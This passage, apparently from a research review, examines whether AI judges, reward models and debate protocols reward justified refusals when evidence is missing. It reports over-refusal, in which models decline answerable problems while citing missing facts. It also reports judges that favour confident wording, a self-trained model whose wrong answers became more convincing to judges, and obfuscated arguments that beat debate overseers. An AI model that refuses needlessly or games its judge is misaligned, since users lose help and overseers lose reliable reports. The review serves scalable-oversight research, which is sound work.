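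They take this as evidence that the models can answer but deny it. But random guessing would get 50% right. If the models knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, 66% accuracy means they could solve about 32% of the problems they had declined. One of them, GPT-5.4-nano, had declined 69% of the problems in one dataset and then got 52.5% of those right, which is close to chance. Even 32% may overstate what the models could have solved on the original attempt, because the second prompt also told them to pay more attention and that the problem could be solved by reasoning.

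Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean", and the models chose these almost as often. They conclude that an extra option triggers refusals whatever it means. But they still asked in the prompt whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", so a model could reasonably use "Cerulean" to mean "undetermined". One response explicitly used the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

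One of their case studies suggests that some refusals were defensible. The facts imply that Jack is human and state that he is "either a human or a phone", and the conclusion to be judged is that Jack is an iPhone. The official answer is "false", which requires reading "either ... or" to mean that he cannot be both. GPT-5.4-nano allowed that he could be both and called the conclusion uncertain, which is correct if "or" is read inclusively.

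### Different tasks or different prompts?

The two findings are compatible because they concern errors on different kinds of question. Xu's main result is about claims that should get no verdict either way, while Ling and colleagues' is about problems that do have an answer. Each study also measured the other kind of question. On 600 undetermined problems, Ling and colleagues' models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time, close to the 83% of claims with insufficient evidence on which Xu's panel declined to pick a side. The studies differ more on questions with an answer, where Ling and colleagues' models declined 34.5% of the time and Xu's panel 21%.

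The prompts probably don't explain that difference, since Xu's pushes much harder toward a noncommittal verdict. The tasks are a more likely explanation. The evidence for a fact-check is usually a few short answers, and one of them often supports one side. A logic problem can need a proof of up to 20 steps, and a model that fails to find it may conclude that none exists. Ling and colleagues found more refusals on problems with longer proofs. They also found that further training to follow instructions increased needless refusals in small models of one family but hardly in larger ones, so the choice of models may matter too. They report that their three main models ran on a partner company's servers and performed very differently from the public versions.

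Judges given an "Unknown" option do not always refuse often. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 judge possible answers to medical exam questions as true, false or unknown. The models chose "unknown" less than 4% of the time, and accuracy never fell by more than about three points. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give the same judges both kinds of task while varying the prompt, and nobody has done so yet.

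The logic problems are more worrying for an overseer. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had chosen "Unknown", the models' explanations cited insufficient facts, rather than a failure to work out the answer, at least 94.6% of the time. A weak judge who likewise mistakes their own failure for missing evidence will approve needless refusals most often on the hardest questions, where a stronger model's answer would be most useful.

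## Do raters and reward models prefer a confident answer to a justified refusal?

Unlike Xu's judges, the judges used in training compare or score finished responses. They may reward a response for sounding confident as well as for what it says.

Such judges can have three habits that are easy to confuse. Suppose the question is again who runs P&G. A judge who prefers "Shailesh Jejurikar is the CEO" to "I believe the CEO is Shailesh Jejurikar" prefers assertive wording. A judge who marks the second sentence wrong, although the passages confirm it, penalizes hedging. If the passages name nobody and a judge prefers either sentence to "The passages do not name the CEO", the judge penalizes a justified refusal. Evidence of one habit is weak evidence of another. For example, that refusal contains no hedge, so a judge who only likes assertive wording has no reason to mark it down.

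### Assertive wording and hedged answers

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, a workshop paper at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Datta and Baitalik separated the preference for assertive wording from the penalty for hedging. They wrote 5,120 short answers to factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English). Half were correct, and half were hedged. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer and had a reference answer to compare it with.

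In a small pilot, the judge scored answers one at a time and seemed to penalize hedging heavily, with 95% for assertive answers and 60% for hedged ones. Part of that gap came from faulty sentence templates. After Datta and Baitalik repaired the templates and added quality checks, the judge assessed 99.8% of the answers correctly, and hedging made no meaningful difference.

Comparing answers in pairs gave a different result. When two answers were equally correct and differed only in style, the judge chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. But it chose an assertive wrong answer over a correct one in only 2 of 1,280 cases.

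The preference may be sensible here, because the reference answer showed the judge that the hedge was unnecessary. Datta and Baitalik add that an assertive sentence looks more like the short reference. They tested one judge with one prompt and did not complete a comparison with human raters, but they cite evidence that people may penalize expressions of uncertainty much less than language models do. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes assertiveness among twelve biases and finds that even strong judges are highly susceptible to several of them. GPT-4o-mini is therefore probably not the only judge that style can sway, but that finding is not specific to confident wording.

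Breaking ties by tone is a more serious problem because overseers usually have no reference answer. A judge who can't tell which of two answers the evidence supports will treat them as tied. Suppose a judge recognizes the supported answer in 70% of pairs and otherwise picks the more assertive one. A supported answer then wins 70% of the time if it is hedged and the unsupported answer is assertive, but it always wins if the tones are swapped. A model trained on these choices would learn to drop its hedges whether or not the evidence justified them.

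Training on pairs can pass the habit on to a reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices and replaces them during training. Many reward models give each response a score *s* and learn from pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss, as Jin, Yuan and colleagues explain in *RAG-RewardBench* (2024). The underlying formula gives the probability that raters prefer response 1 to response 2 as

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))).

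If the training data contained the 1,280 tied pairs, the best-fitting difference in score between assertive and hedged wording would be ln(1,276/4), or about 5.8. An even split would make it zero. If the same judge had scored the same answers one at a time, training on those scores would have given the reward model almost no preference for either style. A developer could leave out pairs that the judge considers equally correct, but this works only if the judge can recognize a real tie.

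### Refusals against unsupported answers

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on refusals. They tested open language models and purpose-built reward models on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of paired responses to questions with supplied passages. The refusal is the better response in pairs where the passages do not contain the answer, and the worse one where they do. The test portion has only about 50 pairs of each kind.

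Each of these pairs contains an answer and a refusal, so the results give all the rates in the payoff model. The judge prefers the refusal on a share *r* of the unanswerable questions and a share *f* of the answerable ones. The thresholds in the table assume that the model answers every answerable question correctly.

| Judge | *r* | *f* | Refusing pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 32% | 7% | never |
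| Ministral-8B | 30% | 26% | never |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 2% | 30% | never |
| SFR-Judge-8B | 50% | 43% | never |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, fine-tuned | 42% | 7% | never |
| Gemma 2-2B, fine-tuned | 68% | 7% | *u* > 0.70 |
| Ministral-8B, fine-tuned | 78% | 7% | *u* > 0.61 |

Before fine-tuning, the open models preferred the refusal in only 20% to 36% of the pairs in which it was right. A model trained against any of them would usually score higher by answering, even if it could identify every question that the passages don't answer. Gemma 2-2B still distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, since it prefers refusals far more often when they are justified, but it prefers them too rarely overall. Skywork-Reward-8B has a worse problem, because it prefers refusals more often when the passages contain the answer than when they don't.

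Franzone and colleagues then fine-tuned several models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the other. Ministral-8B's *r* rose from 30% to 78%, while its *f* fell from 26% to 7%. If the model had only become more lenient toward refusals, *f* would have risen too, so it seems to have become better at telling the cases apart. However, many of the training pairs came from the same benchmark, and the model may have learned how the benchmark's refusals are phrased. With about 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 78% runs from roughly 65% to 87%, which puts the threshold between 0.54 and 0.74.

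Franzone and colleagues scored the open models by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens (word pieces) in each response, rather than by asking for a verdict. A model therefore counts as preferring the response it was more likely to write. Each extra token lowers the sum, which favors short responses. If the benchmark's refusals include explanations and its unsupported answers are brief, length could account for part of the low *r*.

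In a legal benchmark that the same team built, the refusals were instead shorter than the answers they were compared with, averaging 11 or 12 tokens against about 100. The team took 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and made some versions unanswerable by removing the relevant passage and others on its topic. Four models wrote responses. The models correctly refused 95% of the time when the remaining passages were random, compared with about 74% when a search method had picked passages related to the question.

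Training Ministral-8B on these pairs raised its overall accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. After the researchers rewrote responses to make their lengths more similar, training raised accuracy to 81.8%, and adding general pairs raised it to 84.9%. The test also used rewritten responses. Overall accuracy covers faults other than wrong refusals, so the gain on refusals alone could be larger or smaller.

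Judges asked for an explicit score may object to a refusal's brevity rather than to the refusal itself. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), judges gave low scores to one-word replies such as "yes" and "no" in every setup tried, and complained that they were unhelpful. A bare "the context is insufficient" might score poorly for the same reason, even with a judge who agrees with it. Testing this would require comparing a short refusal with one that specifies what is missing.

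Reward models did better on an older test. Jin and colleagues included 217 pairs of responses in which the passages lack the needed information and the better response declines or asks for more. The best of 45 reward models and judges chose correctly in 84.8% of these pairs, the top scorer on the whole benchmark in 74.2%, and GPT-4o-mini in 51.8%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.9%, but what appears to be the same model or a close relative preferred the refusal only 2% of the time in Franzone and colleagues' test.

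How the researchers selected the pairs may explain some of the difference. Jin and colleagues had four commercial models rate the responses and discarded those with inconsistent ratings, which probably left clearer cases. The refusal pairs also cover only questions without enough information, so they provide evidence about *r* but not *f*.

There is little direct evidence from human raters. Jin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 between their labels for the refusal pairs and human annotations, so careful annotators largely agreed with the labels, but ordinary users or hurried raters might choose differently. On public leaderboards, visitors vote between two models' responses to their own prompts, but a vote against a refusal is weak evidence that the visitor rejected a justified one unless someone also checks whether the question had a supported answer.

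Research on safety refusals cannot settle this question. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites user studies in which people preferred such refusals to come with explanations and alternatives. People may want the same when a model lacks evidence, but someone whose harmful request is refused and someone told that a document doesn't contain the answer have different reasons to be dissatisfied.

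### How seeing an answer changes the score

The mere presence of a plausible-looking answer can sway a judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect in judges that had no reference answer. In each round of the main experiment, the small model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school math problems and judged them itself. DPO then trained it to favor the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou also checked answers to 1,319 other problems against a key that the judge never saw.

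Over two rounds, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's usual step-by-step reasoning. With full reasoning, the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is nearly always right can gain little approval by fooling its judge.

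The wrong answers also became more convincing to other judges. A Gemma model that was not used in training approved 92% of them, up from 76%. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to agree, they approved 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average across three. When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead of for getting the judge's approval, the inflation disappeared, so it came from the judge's errors and not from DPO itself.

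Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain had little effect; it still approved 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, the rate fell to 1.2%, even though it could still see the proposed answer. The judge's own answers were correct 97% of the time, so it could solve the problems, but when shown a plausible answer it did not use that ability unless it had to write its own answer first. Having the judge solve each problem without seeing the proposed answer worked about equally well, and using those verdicts as the training reward prevented the inflation.

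All of these problems had answers, so Zhou's model never had to choose between answering and refusing. The method could be extended to cover that choice, though nobody in this experiment tried it. The judge would read the passages, write either an answer or "the passages do not say", and only then look at the response. It would approve an unsupported answer only if it had written the same one, so *b* could not exceed the judge's own rate of answering questions that lack support.

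Two models can easily make the same mistake. If both learned in training that Jon Moeller runs P&G, the judge may write his name from memory and approve the matching reply. A judge that overlooks an answer in the passages would also approve a needless refusal. Zhou found that weak judges gain nothing from committing to an answer first. In a test on programming problems, the judge picked from 16 candidate solutions. Committing first cut the gap between approval and accuracy from 38 to 23 points for a model with 8 billion parameters, but widened it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion. This is a serious limit because scalable oversight is meant for judges that may be unable to do the task themselves.

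Removing the evidence tests more directly whether a judge checks for support. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) asked judges to score a response about an image from 1 to 10, then replaced the image with a black one and asked again. The response was now unsupported, whether or not it was true of the original image. The paper divides the drop in score by the largest drop possible, so a fall from 9 to 7 counts as 2/8, or 0.25. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.91 and Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning on, averaged 0.68. GPT-5.1 averaged only 0.19 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.05, which means these two mostly kept endorsing descriptions of an image they could no longer see.

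Some of the scoring models may have detected the problem without having a way to report it. When Lee and colleagues allowed "N/A" in place of a score, GPT-5 mini, which had averaged 0.11, returned "N/A" for nearly half of such cases.

### Do raters decline when they are unsure?

A "cannot judge" option helps only if raters use it. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared how often physicians and models used one. Five models filled in the blanks in 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards. Ten physicians and nine model raters then marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. The physicians divided most of the questions among themselves, while each model rated all of them. The table shows how often raters abstained, by the difficulty the physicians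 assigned to each question.

| Rater | Easiest | Fairly easy | Fairly hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.6% | 7.0% | 7.5% |

Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, which agreed most closely with the physicians' consensus, never abstained. The physicians' abstention rates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 7% to 41% on the hardest questions.

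Abstaining here meant that the rater did not know enough, not that the evidence was insufficient, so these rates don't measure how raters treat a model's refusal. A model's low abstention rate is not necessarily a fault, because the model may know more than a neurologist does about other specialties. The physicians also agreed poorly on which questions were hard. For these reasons, Philipp and colleagues do not claim that more abstention would have caught the models' mistakes. But their agreement scores leave out abstentions, as such scores often do, so an unsure rater gets no credit for abstaining instead of guessing.

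The rating guidelines could also penalize hedging even if the raters were unbiased. Under them, both physician and model raters had to mark very imprecise or speculative answers as incorrect. The models in this study had to answer with a single medical term and could hardly hedge, but a rater applying the same rule to longer answers might have to fail a cautious one that the evidence fully supported.

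## In theory, can a debater win by saying that the evidence settles nothing?

A judge working alone has to notice when support is missing, and the experiments above suggest that many judges do this badly. In a debate, if one debater says that the passages don't answer the question, the other has a reason to search for a passage that does, because finding one can win the debate.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the scheme in *AI safety via debate*. There, each debater chooses which answer to defend, and one side's gain is the other's loss. An answer may be any sentence of moderate length, so a debater may answer "the passages do not say". They say that only experiments can show where lies are harder to defend than to refute.

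### The logical form of a refusal

To study what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm *H*, which can check a statement but cannot work out hard answers. If a single system offers evidence *x* for an answer to question *q*, it can succeed when some *x* passes the check, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). If an opponent may reply with *y*, the condition becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), which means that there exists an opening statement that passes the check for all replies. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all".

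One passage is enough to prove that an answer is supported, and a judge who sees that passage doesn't have to read the rest. The claim that no answer is supported covers every possible answer and every passage, so one supporting passage refutes it but no single passage can prove it. An adviser in a consultancy who thinks the question has no supported answer therefore has nothing short to show the judge. In a debate, the refuser (the debater who argues for declining to answer) can point to the opponent's failure to produce a supporting passage.

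The larger the packet, the more work an opponent saves the judge by pointing to the relevant passage. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) discusses a similar "for all" claim, that a conference schedule contains no conflicts. If an organizer checks one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/*J*. Suppose that one of 32 passages names the CEO and a refuser says that none does. A judge who reads passages at random has to read 31 of them for a 95% chance of catching the error. An opponent who has already read the packet can show the judge the right one immediately.

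Irving and colleagues prove that, if both sides play perfectly, debates of reasonable length before a fast judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers to a problem in PSPACE gives another problem in PSPACE, so in this idealized setting a justified refusal to answer is no harder to defend than a supported answer. But perfect play may require unlimited computing power, and the proof assumes that the judge makes no mistake about the final statement.

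A debater who refuses to answer because the evidence conflicts is claiming that one passage supports the answer, that another counts against it, and that nothing in the packet resolves the disagreement. The debater can prove the first two claims with quotations. The third is again a "for all" claim, which the opponent can refute by pointing out, for example, that one article is two years older than the other.

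### A challenge to quote the evidence

Suppose the packet is about P&G's products, and the refuser says the packet doesn't name the CEO. The opponent answers "Jon Moeller", and the refuser challenges the opponent to quote a supporting passage. The opponent quotes a sentence saying that Moeller spoke at the launch of a detergent. A program can confirm that the sentence is in the packet, so the judge only has to decide whether it identifies Moeller as the CEO. It doesn't, so the refuser wins. If the packet had contained the words "Jon Moeller, P&G's chief executive", the opponent could have quoted them and won.

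The judge in this example doesn't need to know who runs P&G or read the whole packet. A debater who declines every question loses whenever the opponent finds real support. If both debaters plan to refuse out of laziness, either could win by instead quoting a passage that the other ignored. In the payoff model, the approval rate for needless refusals, *f*, stays low as long as the opponent finds the support and the judge recognizes it. The approval rate for justified refusals, *r*, stays high as long as the judge rejects bad quotations.

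A debater can win this way only if the debate allows the answer that the evidence settles nothing. Irving and colleagues remark that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin came up heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. If heads and tails are the only answers allowed, neither debater can show the judge anything relevant. But if one debater may answer "nobody has shown the coin", the opponent can refute this only by showing it. The question of what the evidence supports has a definite answer even when the evidence leaves the original question open.

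The judge's instructions matter too. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. If one debater says "heads" and the other says "nobody has shown the coin", "heads" would be more useful if it were true, and the judge can't tell whether it is. To reward justified refusals, the judge must be told to reject any answer without support, even if it might be right.

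### How the challenge can fail

A debater who says that the evidence settles nothing can lose if the judge accepts a quotation that doesn't support the opponent's answer, and the opponent may get several chances to find one. If the judge accepts each bad quotation with probability 0.1, and the attempts are independent, the debater survives one attempt with probability 0.9 but five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. For the debater to have a 95% chance of surviving five attempts, the judge could wrongly accept only about 1% of bad quotations. Real attempts would not be independent. An opponent who learns which kinds of bad quotation the judge accepts will succeed more often than this calculation predicts, while one who keeps offering near-copies of a rejected quotation will gain little from the extra attempts.

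Zhang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a person who questions a single model about its claim. The probability that the person accepts a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model responds adequately and the person checks correctly. With more rounds, the person catches more false claims, but a true claim has more chances to fail. In their protocol, the person rejects the claim by default if the rounds run out before it has passed enough checks. A designer who adopted this rule would have to choose the claim carefully, because running out of rounds would help the refuser if the claim were "the passages support Moeller" but would help the opponent if it were "the passages support no answer".

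Limiting the opponent to one quotation would protect the refuser from repeated attempts, but it would also block support that is spread over several passages. In the Acme example, it takes three passages together to establish that the founder was born in France. The opponent must be able to present all three as one exhibit, and the judge must check that they fit together, which is harder than reading a sentence. The refuser's claim also becomes much broader. A packet of 32 passages contains 4,960 sets of three, and a refusal is justified only if none of them supports an answer.

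Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study scattered evidence with a simplified game called feature debate. The world consists of many separate facts, or features, and a debater reveals one each turn. The judge starts with correct prior probabilities, updates them on the revealed features, and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to the resulting estimate. If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, either debater could reveal everything relevant, so the best strategy is to tell the truth. With fewer rounds, the judge's estimate can be far from the truth.

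Whether a packet supports no answer depends on every passage in it. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that none of the 32 passages supports an answer and that exactly one does. After three rounds, the two debaters have revealed six passages, all irrelevant. A judge who updates as in feature debate now puts the probability that nothing supports an answer at only 55%. A judge who also reasons that the opponent would have shown a supporting passage if there were one could be almost certain that there is none. The refuser therefore needs a judge who treats the opponent's failure to show a supporting passage as evidence, which is reasonable only if the opponent is good at searching and wants to win. Kovařík and Carey mention that a judge could be allowed to ignore uninformative debates, but a debate the refuser should win can look uninformative, since nobody has shown anything relevant.

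### When nobody can find the flaw

An opponent may also know that support exists without being able to find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a number *x* that is the product of two very large primes. A dishonest debater says that *x* is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows the opponent that *x* is not prime, so at least one of these claims is false, but no known method finds the factors fast enough to tell which. Whatever range the opponent challenges, the dishonest debater divides it again, and the debate will probably end on a range that contains no factor.

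This is the obfuscated arguments problem. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) define an obfuscated argument as one with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. The false claim about *x* has the same form as a needless refusal, since both are false claims that something does not exist. The problem is unlikely to matter with 32 short passages, because the opponent can read them all. It is a greater danger when the support is a long derivation, as in the logic problems that Ling and colleagues used.

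The same problem can defeat an honest refuser. Suppose the opponent defends an unsupported answer with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The refuser may be sure that the evidence doesn't establish the conclusion but unable to say which step is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. The judge can't simply side with the refuser, because a dishonest refuser could make the same vague objection to a sound argument of the same length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, so the problem is not confined to number theory.

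An earlier proposal, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), avoids the problem by requiring one debater to write out the entire argument in steps that a human could check. The other debater can then point to a bad step, and the human judges only a small, fixed number of steps however long the argument is. A debater who says that the evidence settles nothing therefore has to find one flaw in the opponent's argument, and doesn't have to show that every other possible argument fails. But complete arguments can be extremely long, and the original debate game was attractive partly because debaters could skip most of the details.

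### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to keep debates short by giving the two sides different jobs. A prover argues for an answer, and an estimator says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the argument into subclaims. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false among them.
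3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks down that subclaim in the same way, and the estimator gives new probabilities. The prover gains if they differ from the old estimate in the predicted direction and loses if they differ in the other direction.
5. After several rounds, a human judges the last small claim, and the prover's final reward depends on how far the estimate was from that judgment.

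Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that each is 90% likely to be true but that they are not all true, so the conclusion fails. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover uses the same trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Rewards are proportional to these errors, so the prover earns very little. The estimator can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument by stating the right amount of doubt, without finding the flaw.

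The main theorem has two parts. Completeness means that an honest prover earns at least a certain average reward against any estimator. Soundness means that for every prover there is an estimator that can keep the prover's average reward close to that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover gets right. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the extra computing power grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few.

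The theorem covers only questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that a human could check, given enough time. "Is Jon Moeller the CEO?" doesn't qualify if the packet is the only evidence and has no information about who the CEO is. "Do these passages support an answer?" can qualify, because a patient human could check every passage and, if necessary, every combination. But if support could require a derivation of any length, there may be no practical way to prove that no such derivation exists.

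Completeness also requires that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Overturning a quarter of the favorable studies would remove the majority, so ρ = 4. The smallest reward guaranteed to an honest prover is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the argument, so the guaranteed reward is much smaller for unstable arguments.

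Under this definition, ρ can be very different for the two sides of a dispute about support. Suppose a prover splits the question about the 32 passages into one subclaim per passage. If exactly one passage supports an answer, the conclusion can change only if the verdict on that passage changes, so ρ = 1. If none does, changing the verdict on any one passage overturns the refusal. When exactly one of the 32 verdicts is wrong, each with probability 1/32, the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ = 32. The prover can reduce ρ to 2 by repeatedly dividing the packet in half, but this requires a depth of five, and the guaranteed reward is 1/64. That reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of passages. A prover can therefore win with a justified refusal, but the theorem guarantees no real saving over checking the passages one by one.

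The estimator can also beat a prover who is right. If the prover can find only unstable arguments, the estimator wins by assigning slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. Buhl and colleagues describe the result as no answer, which they consider safe but not very useful if it happens often. The prover's defeat doesn't show that the evidence is insufficient, since a fully supported answer would lose in the same way if its argument were unstable. An overseer who took every such defeat as proof of missing support would approve many needless refusals.

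The guarantees are also averages over many questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the rewards favor a prover who usually answers correctly, not that the judge can tell who is right in a particular debate. The first preprint's definition of stability contained an error that affected the main theorem. The definition given here is from a July 2026 revision, which has three additional authors who found and fixed the error.

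### A verifier who can say "don't know"

Merlin-Arthur classifiers, which Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues introduced for images, let the judge decline to answer. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Neural Concept Verifier* as a game with three players. Arthur, the judge, has to classify an image but sees only a few selected features. Either Merlin selects them to help Arthur find the correct class, or Morgana selects them to mislead him. Arthur doesn't know who made the selection, and may name a class or answer ⊥, which means "don't know".

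If *y* is the correct class, *S* is Merlin's selection, *Ŝ* is Morgana's and *A* is Arthur's verdict, then

completeness = P[*A*(*S*) = *y*],

soundness = P[*A*(*Ŝ*) is *y* or ⊥].

Completeness is how often Arthur names the right class with Merlin's help, and soundness is how often Morgana fails to make him name a wrong one. An Arthur who always answers "don't know" has 100% soundness but 0% completeness. He is useless as a verifier, so researchers have to report the two numbers together. In the payoff model, a judge who approves every refusal also looks good if researchers measure *r* but not *f*.

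High completeness and soundness also limit how much Arthur can rely on irrelevant features. In *Bounding Hallucinations*, Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025) consider two equally common classes, where learning the class gives one bit of information. If completeness and soundness are both 90%, Merlin's selections must carry at least about 0.28 bits about the class, under the theory's assumptions. Some of these assumptions are hard to check. Turan and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's and on how the features are correlated, neither of which researchers can generally estimate from data.

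In this theory every image has a correct class, so "don't know" is never the correct label for a whole image. The verifier can safely answer "don't know" when it is shown a misleading selection, but neither Merlin nor Morgana argues for that answer. A verifier can therefore score perfectly without recognizing when all the evidence together leaves the question open. To reward that skill, a designer has to include inputs for which "don't know" is the right answer.

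### Merlin and Morgana with retrieved documents

Deiseroth and colleagues apply the game to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Arthur is the answering model itself, so they use the theory to train the model being overseen rather than its overseer. For each question, a program hides one sentence (or one word piece) at a time and measures how this changes the model's probability of giving the correct answer. Merlin hides the text that helps least, and Morgana hides the text the model needs to avoid a wrong answer. Each hides 60% of the document. The model then trains on the original document and both altered versions, with nothing to indicate which is which.

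The researchers compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on three small models. The table shows the change from ordinary fine-tuning to Merlin-Arthur training on two sets of questions, counting only questions the model answered correctly from the full document. HotpotQA questions require information from several passages, and all of them are answerable.

| Model | HotpotQA, completeness | HotpotQA, soundness | TriviaQA, soundness |
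|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98% → 90% | 26% → 90% | 91% → 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% → 94% | 28% → 92% | 95% → 93% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99% → 93% | 24% → 92% | 92% → 85% |

On HotpotQA, the models became far less likely to give a wrong answer when the evidence was missing, and completeness fell by only five to eight points. Accuracy on the full documents rose slightly. On TriviaQA, where soundness was already high, the new training did not raise it for any model and lowered it for two.

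Soundness in this experiment also counts a correct answer as a success when the supporting text is hidden. If a model remembers that Jon Moeller was P&G's CEO and says so after Morgana has hidden the only passage that names him, the answer is unsupported but still raises the score. In a post for the company Aleph Alpha, also titled *Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu describes a later version in which the model must decline to answer when given Morgana's documents. This version distinguishes supported answers from merely true ones, but only if Morgana has removed the support. Hiding one sentence at a time can miss duplicates. If two sentences name the CEO, hiding either one barely affects the model, so both may look unimportant and stay in. Training would then punish a supported answer. This may be rare, since Parcalabescu reports that the method's choices agree closely with those of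 an exhaustive search.

Under the stricter version, a model that always answers fails on Morgana's documents, and one that always declines fails on Merlin's. No judge has to decide which refusals are justified, because the program that altered the document also supplies a label for whether the model should answer or decline. An overseer who receives a real question with an unfamiliar packet has no such label.

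Parcalabescu also reports a small test on German planning law, using the case file of a hydrogen pipeline. Models had to say whether the file showed that a legal condition was met, showed that it wasn't, or didn't settle the matter. All of them were told to decline if the information was insufficient. The file settled 78 of the 100 items. On the other 22, an internal model trained with the game declined 20 times, and the same model without that training declined 11 times. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 16 times, and the newer Claude Opus 5 only 6 times. Each model answered each item once, and the company was testing its own product.

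The specially trained model gave only 5 wrong verdicts on the 100 items, against 15 for Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 was still the most accurate overall. With 15 wrong verdicts, Opus 4.8 was at most 85% accurate, and the trained model was no more accurate than that. Since only 5 of its verdicts were wrong, the trained model must have declined to give a verdict on at least 10 of the 78 items that the file settled.

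## What have debate experiments with hidden passages tested?

Most debate experiments have used the format described earlier, in which the judge sees only what the debaters quote from a hidden story. The stories usually come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them old science fiction. For each question, researchers keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and each debater defends one of the two.

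As in the P&G example, the judge must decide from quotations whether a document supports an answer. But in these experiments the document is always supposed to support one of the two answers offered.

### Debates between people

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers argued for each answer and then rebutted each other's arguments. The judges were the 16 freelancers who had done best in a pilot with 32. Judges could look at the story for up to five minutes per judgment, so it was only partly hidden. They answered on a seven-point slider that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, and they could abstain by choosing the middle. In half of the conditions they saw the arguments and the supporting quotations, and in the other half they saw only the quotations.

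Under the first bonus scheme, abstaining earned $0.15, while a fully confident answer earned $0.60 if right and lost $0.60 if wrong. A judge who was less than about 60% sure therefore did best to abstain. The judges abstained less than the researchers had expected, so a second scheme raised the threshold to about 75%. The table shows the judges' final verdicts.

| Incentive to abstain | Judges saw | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
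|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Weak | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong | Quotations only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strong | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

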